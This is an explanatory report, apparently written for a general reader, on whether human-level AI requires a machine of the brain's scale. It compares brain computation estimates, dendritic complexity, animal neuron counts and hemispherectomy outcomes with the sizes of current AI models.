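# Whether machines need to match the human brain's scale to reach human-level general intelligence, and whether people keep an advantage on human-scale problems

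## What do "brain-scale", "human-level" and "human-scale problems" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do nearly all the thinking work that people do. Researchers disagree about what such a machine would require. Some hold that it must be about as large as a human brain, since the brain is the only known system that does this work. Others hold that the brain is most sophisticated on the problems of ordinary human life, so machines can outperform people on many narrow tasks (single, well-defined ones such as chess or reading a medical scan) and still not outperform them on nearly all tasks.

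The terms in this debate have no fixed meanings. In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may have arrived, or may be about to arrive, with its model Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed that some older definitions of AGI were met several years ago, while others require essential faculties that today's systems still lack.

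### Neural networks, parameters and FLOP

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, loosely inspired by the neurons of biological brains. Each node receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it arrived on, combines the results and passes a new number forward. These connection strengths, called weights, make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. The rest are biases and other trainable values, according to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress.

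These numbers, the parameters, are set through training. Developers run a very large number of examples through the network, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to reduce the errors in the output. Bengio and colleagues report that the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the trained model on a new input to compute an output is called inference, and the parameters ordinarily don't change during it. Brains don't separate learning from working in this way, which is one reason comparisons between brains and models need care.

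This report measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) does 10²¹ FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it.

### Five ways to be as large as a brain

"Brain-scale" means about as large as the human brain, but the term has no definite meaning until someone states which of at least five possible measures they are using.

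| Measure | In a person | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Synapses, the connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Operations per second | Signals crossing synapses each second, converted into FLOP/s | FLOP/s while the model runs |
| Total computation in learning | Operations per second, times the seconds spent learning | Training compute, in FLOP |
| Data | Hours of experience | Words, images and other training examples |
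| Energy | Power that the brain draws | Electricity for chips and cooling |

A machine can be far above the brain on one of these measures and far below it on another. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly what one person would produce by talking without a pause for over 5,000 years (Griffiths, 2020, *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*). Yet GPT-3 had far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses, so whether it was "brain-scale" depends on the measure used.

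Speed can also make up for size. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of neurons and processors. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A chip can reuse the same circuit many times between two firings of a neuron, so a machine might match the brain's operations per second with far fewer working parts.

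Matching the brain's rate of computation is also different from matching its total. Thirty years is close to 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs the equivalent of R operations per second performs about R × 10⁹ by the age of thirty. A cluster a thousand times faster would do as much in about eleven days. A developer can therefore reach the total by running slow machines for a long time, or by paying for the electricity to run fast ones.

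It is also unclear when human learning starts. Griffiths suggests that one can view evolution as a kind of pre-training, which gave people useful expectations about the world before birth. Including evolution makes the human totals for data and computation far larger than those for a single lifetime, which provides less than a million hours of experience.

Energy differs from the other measures of brain scale. AI Impacts notes that energy needs and the limits birth sets on head size constrained human brains in ways that would not apply to artificial ones. A supercomputer, for example, can fill a warehouse. Few people would say that a machine must use at least as much power as a brain to think as well, so energy matters more to the cost of machine intelligence than to whether it is possible.

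### Human-level, but compared with whom?

Human-level general intelligence is the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do, at least as well as people skilled at them. Cognitive tasks include analysing data, writing and making decisions, but not physical work. "Level" refers only to results. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, thinking in the way they do; a system may have either without the other. Level is also separate from breadth; Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

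People differ enormously, however, so the target depends heavily on who is chosen for comparison. The lowest bar in common use is one person. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, choose a well-educated adult and test for ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and mathematics. They expressly rule out a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated adults know. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a similar bar for what he calls minimal AGI, which means handling the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*.

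In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current language models are human-level when measured against an individual person. According to Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, they argue that no single person can do every cognitive task, so it makes no sense to require that of a machine.

A much higher standard is to match the best person at each task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists targets that people use, including an AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Legg's "full AGI" is close to this, because it includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Other standards fall between the extremes, such as the "expert" grade in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which is at or above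 the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The definition at the start of this discussion is also in between. It requires an AI to translate as well as a good translator, do accounts as well as a good accountant, and so on across occupations. The AI doesn't have to match the best person in any occupation, but no living person meets the standard in all of them.

Even a single term can have two definitions. The forecasting review defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the ability to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. In the expert surveys that AI Impacts describes in *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page it has since updated, the same phrase means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecast based on one definition therefore doesn't apply to the other. The price condition also matters, because a machine that did a lawyer's work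 for ten billion dollars a year would show that machines can do the work but wouldn't displace any lawyers.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues for giving up "human-level" as a theoretical term because people vary, which leaves the term without a well-defined reference point. This seems right as an objection to a mathematical definition. It is a smaller problem in practice, because one can choose a reference group and measure against it, as definitions based on a percentile of skilled adults do.

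Finally, one can compare a machine with humanity as a whole. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is collective from the start, a matter of shared language, institutions and learning that builds up over generations. This comparison is sensible for asking whether machines could replace science, but it fits badly with talk of brain-scale because it sets the machine against some eight billion brains.

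If the standard for human-level general intelligence is skill at every task, the human brain does not prove that a machine of the brain's size could meet it, because, as AI Impacts explains, no single brain matches every other brain at every task. Suppose each brain could hold only the knowledge for one career. A machine able to do any career would then have to store much more than a brain does, perhaps hundreds of times more, minus whatever knowledge the careers share. The whole population of brains does prove that human-level general intelligence is possible, since together they can do any task as well as the person best at it, for the price of that person's labour.

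The same standard also makes "human-level" a misleading description of the first machine to meet it. Skills improve at different rates, as AI Impacts points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, so by the time the weakest reaches the human standard, the others will be well past it, as arithmetic has been for a long time.

### Human-scale problems

"Human-scale problem" has no standard definition. The best starting point is an argument by Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, that three limits shape the problems human minds have to solve. People have limited time (at most one lifetime of experience), limited computation (a single brain of fixed capacity) and limited communication (nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another). Together, he writes, these limits define problems "at a very specific human scale".

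As a working definition, a human-scale problem is one of the size, speed and kind that one person meets in life. Examples are making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, working out why a colleague has gone quiet in a meeting, and learning a new job from a few weeks of instruction. Searching millions of chess positions before each move is outside human scale because it needs more computation than a brain can do in the time. Reading every paper in a scientific field is outside it because a life is too short. Coordinating a thousand agents, each of which must know at once what all the others know, is outside it because human communication is too limited.

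Some activities are human-scale or not depending on how the task is set. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from any starting position, which never takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions form a gigantic lookup table with little pattern. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. Solving the cube is therefore well within human scale if a person can use a method they have memorised, but not if they must use the fewest possible moves. For reading, the scale depends on the amount of text and the time allowed. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* mentions that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. A person can do something similar with a few pages.

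Whether a problem counts as "human-scale" has to depend on its conditions, not on who solves it better. If the term meant "whatever people still do better than machines", people would win at human-scale problems by definition, and the term would be useless. It also matters whether a limit belongs to the problem or only to the people who face it. A person who must recognise a tiger after seeing one or two has to learn from little data, but a machine that has already processed a million photographs of tigers does not. When a company changes its procedures and only three examples of the new ones exist, both the person and the machine have little data.

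It is hard to say how much physical skill should count towards human-level intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, included physical skill in his coffee test, which requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A cognitive definition still counts the seeing, planning and learning involved in making coffee, but not the strength of the gripper. Excluding the whole activity would remove some of the tasks on which people may be hardest to beat.

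### The two claims, premise by premise

With the terms settled, the claim about size comes out as a short argument:

1. The human brain has human-level general intelligence, and it has a certain size on a stated measure.
2. No method can produce the same intelligence in a system much smaller on that measure.
3. So a machine with human-level general intelligence must be at least about brain-scale.

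The number in premise 1 comes from measuring the brain, and the difficulty about one brain and many careers applies to this premise too. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Comparisons between AI systems and brains bear on it directly, and so does algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less training compute. Forecasters have often relied on a different claim, that a machine of the brain's size would be enough. Size could be necessary but not sufficient, or the reverse, and the record of past forecasts mostly tests whether it is sufficient.

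The claim about specialisation takes more steps:

1. Human intelligence fits human-scale problems, and is much weaker outside them.
2. Human-scale problems make up a large share of the cognitive tasks that people do.
3. Skill at narrow tasks does not carry over readily to human-scale problems.
4. So machines may pass people on many narrow tasks and still not pass them on nearly all.

Premise 1 is disputed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is among those who insist that brains are general. Evidence about which skills are hard for machines bears on this premise, while the spread of AI abilities from one domain to another tests premise 3. The advantage described in the conclusion could also be temporary. For it to last, the argument needs a further premise, that machines cannot make up the difference by other means, such as more data, faster hardware or copying what one system has learned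 into another. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) fully accept premise 1 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but their goal for AI is still a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do.

Neither claim implies the other. If general intelligence needs as many connections as a brain has, but any network of that size, properly trained, acquires every human skill together, then the size claim is true and the specialisation claim is false. If a network a thousandth the size of the brain could do everything a person can, but the methods known to engineers produce only machines that surpass people at narrow tasks such as chess and theorem proving, then the size claim is false and the specialisation claim is true. Both claims could also be true, or both false.

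Writers have also sometimes conflated size and method. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, discuss an early definition of AGI that required a system to rival the human brain in complexity. They reply that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, succeeds without learning as people do, which suggests that AGI does not need brain-like processes. That is a fair point about method, but it does not refute the claim about size, because a network that works nothing like a brain might still need as many connections.

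The evidence for the two claims overlaps in one place. Epoch AI argues that the brain runs many algorithms, some better than their AI counterparts and some worse. If so, a machine could match some human abilities at less than the brain's scale, but would need more than that scale to match the abilities evolution has refined the longest.

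## How large is the human brain, measured as a computer?

The claim that a thinking machine must match the brain's scale requires a figure for the brain's computing power. Researchers can estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do the same work as the brain. They cannot measure this directly, because neurons do not do arithmetic in steps that an observer could count, and neuroscientists disagree about which of the brain's processes matter to thought.

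The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task that a typical brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. The estimate covers the abilities of one brain, not the combined skills of people in every occupation.

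Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to planning a bridge. Someone unsure whether they have enough bricks can count those in an old bridge across the same river. If it contains 100,000, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, an estimate for the brain gives an amount of computing that would be enough, but doesn't establish the minimum needed.

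### Counting the signals between neurons

A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a branching fibre that ends in synapses. When the spike reaches a synapse, it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The simplest way to measure the brain as a computer is to count each arrival as one operation. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and a spike reaches each of them between 1 and 100 times a second, it performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. In a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that adds up to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Forecasters have used lifetime totals like these to predict when machines would catch up.

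Both inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith puts the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and thinks that 100 spikes a second is too high as an average. Neurons can fire that fast, but each spike uses energy. He relies partly on an estimate by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that 13 a second would use more than the whole body does. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second. Electrodes in human patients often record higher averages, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts at 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, but electrodes may miss neurons that rarely fire.

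Carlsmith then estimates how much computation is needed each time a signal arrives at a synapse. Adding the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage takes one FLOP, but he allows up to 100 in case the timing of the signal or some other detail matters. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He separately allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether it fires, which gives the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. Modeling how synapses change during learning probably fits within that range too, because many of the changes are slow.

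This is the mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight. It relies on the principle that whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces those signals correctly can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The sum omits some of the brain's signals, including hormones, gases that diffuse through tissue, and direct electrical links between cells. Carlsmith guesses that these matter but add little to the total computation, since they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

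Earlier calculations of this kind gave between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the estimates come from multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates and would share any error in that method.

### Scaling up from a part whose job a program can do

A second approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer program can already do, measure the program's FLOP/s, and scale up to the whole brain. This avoids the question of what happens inside neurons.

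The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is the oldest example. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks trained to predict its output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the whole brain.

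Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), the middle version of the sum goes as follows:

1. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
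2. The program is less robust than a person, so multiply by 100 to allow for the gap. That gives 10¹² FLOP/s.
3. The visual cortex holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. Suppose that 1% of its capacity goes to this kind of sorting. The task then occupies 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain.
4. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The result ranges from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, depending on how generous or cautious the assumptions are. Carlsmith describes his inputs for steps 2 and 3 as "very made-up". Nobody knows what share of the visual cortex classifies images, and there may be no definite share, since the same tissue also takes part in prediction, movement and learning. The estimate is still a useful check, because a result far above 10¹⁷ requires assuming that the program does only a tiny fraction of the work done by a very small part of the brain.

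### Limits set by energy and by communication

Physics sets a kind of upper limit on the brain's computing speed. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If an ideal computer erased only one bit per FLOP, it could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the same power. The limit falls to about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with the multiplication circuits of today's chips.

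The ceiling applies only to erasing bits, and in theory a device can compute a great deal while erasing very few, so Carlsmith treats it as persuasive rather than airtight. The better argument for it is that living tissue is far less efficient than the theoretical ideal. He cites one estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each bit. Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by those factors gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. The division is loose, because a bit that reaches a synapse is not the same as a FLOP, but the result is in roughly the same range as the estimate from counting spikes.

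The brain still uses far less energy per operation than AI hardware. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) assumes the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. For AI hardware in real use in 2026, Sharma assumes about 10¹² operations per joule. On these figures, a machine can match the brain's speed but needs 50 to 5,000 times the power.

Carlsmith's last method starts from communication, because a computer that can do arithmetic much faster than it can move data would spend its time waiting for data. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* measures communication in traversed edges per second, which is how fast a computer can follow links through a large random network. If each spike arrival counts as following one link, a brain follows roughly 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links per second. Supercomputers tend to have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every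 link they can follow per second, so a brain with the same ratio would run at about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have the same ratio as supercomputers, and there is no strong reason why they should. Carlsmith also reports a cruder comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who judged the brain's communication to be no better than that of a single V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020. That would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

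### How far to trust 10¹⁵

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. Over thirty years, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s adds up to about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the full range of mechanistic estimates adds up to 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. These totals include sleep and everything the brain did besides learning, so they are only a rough guide to the computation needed to train a mind.

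The central figure is uncertain. Nobody can record from all of a neuron's synapses at once in a living animal, so nobody knows exactly what a neuron does with its inputs. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no computer model of the worm behaved like the real animal across a wide range of conditions. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models could reproduce specific behaviours.

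Better recordings might not be enough either. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, which they could observe and alter as they liked. They found interesting patterns but no useful account of how the chip processes information. If those methods fail on a chip that people designed, estimates of what neural circuits compute should have wide margins of error.

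Carlsmith acknowledges that the experts he interviewed may also lean towards low figures because of how he chose them. Some started from simple models and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the full biology and wanted evidence that any of it could be left out. No experiment has yet settled which starting point is right.

FLOP/s also measures only processing speed. A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could not do the brain's work if it had too little memory, or if its connections were too slow to supply its processors with data.

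The more important doubt about the size claim is whether the computing power that is enough to match the brain is also necessary. Evolution had to keep the brain within limits on energy and head size, build it from cells, and modify earlier designs rather than start afresh. Engineers are free of these constraints, and Carlsmith finds the considerations that point below his range more convincing than those that point above it. Christiano supplied the best argument on the other side. He expected that the brain does at least some tasks that take up most of its capacity, using methods close to the most efficient possible. A much smaller machine would fail at those tasks. Carlsmith does not investigate the idea, and nobody has yet produced a list of such tasks.

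### Why estimates for copying a brain reach 10³⁰

There are also much larger figures, but most are estimates of the computing needed to reproduce the brain's inner workings, which is a different question. Zanichelli and colleagues call a system a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original by any means, and an emulation if it also reproduces the original's internal chain of causes, down to some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

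The cost of an emulation depends on the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated it level by level in a 2008 study, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. Carlsmith and AI Impacts both quote from its figures:

| What the model reproduces | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² |
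| Concentrations of chemicals within cells | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which excludes the estimate for simulating single molecules. The range is wide because researchers don't know which details an emulation can leave out, not because they disagree about the number of neurons. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, participants mostly expected the necessary level of detail to fall between individual spikes and cell chemistry, two levels whose computing requirements differ by a factor of ten million.

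The estimate also depends on the method of calculation. Most brain models update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. With 10¹⁵ synapses and a thousand updates a second at each, that is 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update takes further arithmetic. Counting only spikes, as Carlsmith does, gives a thousandth as many or fewer for the same synapses. The choice of neuron model matters too. The simplest spiking model needs 4 to 40 FLOP to simulate a neuron for a millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, can need more than a thousand.

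Computers can already run crude models of the brain at full scale. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that Lu and colleagues built with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. After being adjusted to match brain scans, it could partly predict how volunteers would rate emotional pictures, but it did not think or talk. The experiment shows that hardware for a brain-sized network exists, but also that such a network can do little without the right wiring and synapse strengths, which no one has measured for a human brain.

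A machine that only has to do what people do needs almost none of this. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes far more operations than adding two numbers, and the extra operations do not improve the answer. The figures of 10²² and above therefore matter to anyone who hopes to preserve a particular person's mind, but they have very little bearing on how large a machine must be to work as well as a human mind.

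### Is one neuron worth a whole network?

One objection, which would raise even the lower estimates, is that a neuron in the cortex does more computation than a unit in an artificial network. The unit only weights and combines its inputs, whereas the neuron receives its inputs along dendrites, tree-like branches that can produce small spikes of their own before anything reaches the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts that in 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed that predicting the output of a single pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, takes an artificial network of at least two layers, one representing the branches and another the cell body.

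The best-known experiment, published by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021, is the opening chapter of Beniaguev (2023), *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. They fed signals into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the firing, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. An accurate match took a network of five to eight layers, mainly because of NMDA receptors, whose effect on the cell depends on what neighbouring synapses are doing. When they removed those receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

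If each neuron does as much computation as a deep network, the brain is a far larger computer than its synapse count suggests. Carlsmith calculated that running a network like Beniaguev's for each neuron could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times his central estimate for the brain.

Later work has lowered that figure. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a more compact artificial neuron with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. With a few thousand parameters, it matches the same kind of detailed cell model that earlier networks needed millions of parameters to match. If each parameter requires two operations every millisecond, and all 10¹¹ neurons need this many parameters, the estimate for the whole brain is somewhat under 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Even this is probably too high, since about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and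 most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs each.

The compact model uses a few thousand parameters for one neuron. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so this is roughly one parameter per synapse. A neuron is certainly worth much more than one unit in an artificial neural network, but this result gives little reason to think that a synapse is worth much more than one parameter.

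Both experiments copied a computer model of a rat neuron, not a living cell. Human neurons may do more. Those in the upper layers of the cortex have about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite on average, against 5.5 in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that, in computer models, one of these human neurons can support about 25 separate dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. Both differences are roughly a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

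Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested more directly whether complicated neurons are a good use of resources. They built networks from the compact artificial neurons, held the total number of parameters (adjustable values) fixed, and varied the design from many simple neurons to a few complicated ones. On two tasks, adding pairs of spoken digits and predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, the best networks lay in between. When they quadrupled the number of parameters on the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 internal memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25. So neither the number of neurons nor the complexity of each one is a good measure of a network's size on its own. The number of parameters is a better measure, although two networks with the same number can still differ in skill.

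### Do larger brains make cleverer animals?

Brain size alone does not explain why people are more intelligent than whales. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, while some whales have brains of 5 to 10 kilograms, according to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*. An older measure compares brain size with body size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that human brains are about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our size. But this measure does not consistently match intelligence either, since capuchin monkeys score higher on it than gorillas, which are more capable.

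Counting neurons gives a more sensible ranking. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, dissolved half of a whale's brain piece by piece into a uniform liquid, counted the cell nuclei in samples and doubled the result. The brain weighed 2.7 kilograms, about twice as much as a person's. Its cortex contained 3.2 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in a human cortex and about 8 billion in a gorilla's or orangutan's. The count puts the whale level with macaques, baboons, elephants and macaws.

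Elephants show why the location of neurons matters. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human total. But almost 98% were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion.

The whale figures are disputed. Earlier researchers, counting cells in thin slices under a microscope, estimated 13 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale and over 37 billion for the pilot whale, more than twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think those teams sampled too little tissue, but their own result comes from half of one brain. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* argues that many whales and dolphins rival primates in learning, social life and culture. If both that claim and the low counts are right, a few billion cortical neurons can support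 quite sophisticated behaviour.

Birds are a stronger example. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has roughly 1.2 billion neurons in the region that corresponds to the cortex. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion there, slightly more than a rhesus monkey, whose brain is four times heavier. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika et al., 2020) tested eight young ravens on tasks designed for primates. They performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities, cause and effect, and social learning. Neuron density explains only part of what these birds can do, because apes still have several times as many neurons.

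Ravens achieved results similar to those of apes on a range of problems with a fraction of the neurons, which is hard to reconcile with a strict link between brain size and ability. But eight birds and one set of tests are not enough to show that ravens are as intelligent as apes in general.

Organisation accounts for part of the difference. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a brain of about 60 grams, only slightly lighter than a cynomolgus monkey's. According to *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque*, the capybara's cortex consists almost entirely of areas for sensing and movement, with very little of the association cortex that combines information from different sources. Werbos and Wack (2026) go further in *Beyond scaling*, proposing that rodents, primates, humans and whales have different brain architectures and that growth alone could not turn one into another. This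 is a theory, and the evidence so far fits a weaker claim, that more neurons help when they are in the right place.

No other species has human-level intelligence, so comparisons with animals cannot show how much of the human brain is necessary for it.

### Brain size among people

Healthy adults' brains weigh roughly 1,000 to 2,000 grams, and all of them support human intelligence. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nave and colleagues, in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), found a correlation of 0.19 using brain scans of 13,608 adults from a British national database, after accounting for height, sex, age and social background. Cox and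 colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.28 among 29,004 people from the same database, using a measure of general ability that combined several tests.

Squaring the correlation shows that brain volume accounts for about 4 to 8% of the variation in test scores. The rest comes from other sources, including measurement error. On an IQ scale, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score 3 to 4 points higher on average. The link seems to be real, since it was still present in a large sample with careful controls, but it is small, and volume is only a rough proxy for the number of neurons or synapses.

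Hemispherectomy provides a harsher test. Surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) followed 71 children after the operation. Of the 53 with suitable IQ scores, 34 changed by less than 15 points, though many had scored poorly beforehand because of the disease. Some patients do very well. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood and found the usual brain networks intact in the remaining half, with more communication between networks than in other people. Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested how well such patients recognise words and faces, tasks that normally depend on opposite hemispheres. The patients averaged above 80% correct, significantly below the comparison group.

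These patients show that a person can hold a conversation, learn and in some cases hold a job with about half the usual cortex, though not that half a brain is as good as a whole one. Most had the operation young, when the brain reorganises most easily, and in many the missing half had worked badly from the start. Researchers also tend to study the patients who recovered best. The cases halve the amount of cortex known to be enough for these abilities, while estimates of the brain's computing power range over a factor of ten thousand.

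## Have machines needed to match the brain's size to match its abilities?

Artificial neural networks are a more direct test of the size claim than animals or surgical patients, because engineers know how many parts a network has and can change the number. The best models of 2026 write software, translate languages and prove theorems. They are larger than a brain on some measures and much smaller on others.

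| Measure | Human brain | Large models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, central estimate 10¹⁵ | About 10¹³ FLOP/s while writing one answer |
| Total computation in learning | 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty years, central estimate 10²⁴ | Under 10²⁶ FLOP for most Claude models |
| Data | 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood | About 10¹³ tokens |
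| Energy | 20 watts | Megawatts for months in training, about 10 watts while writing one answer |

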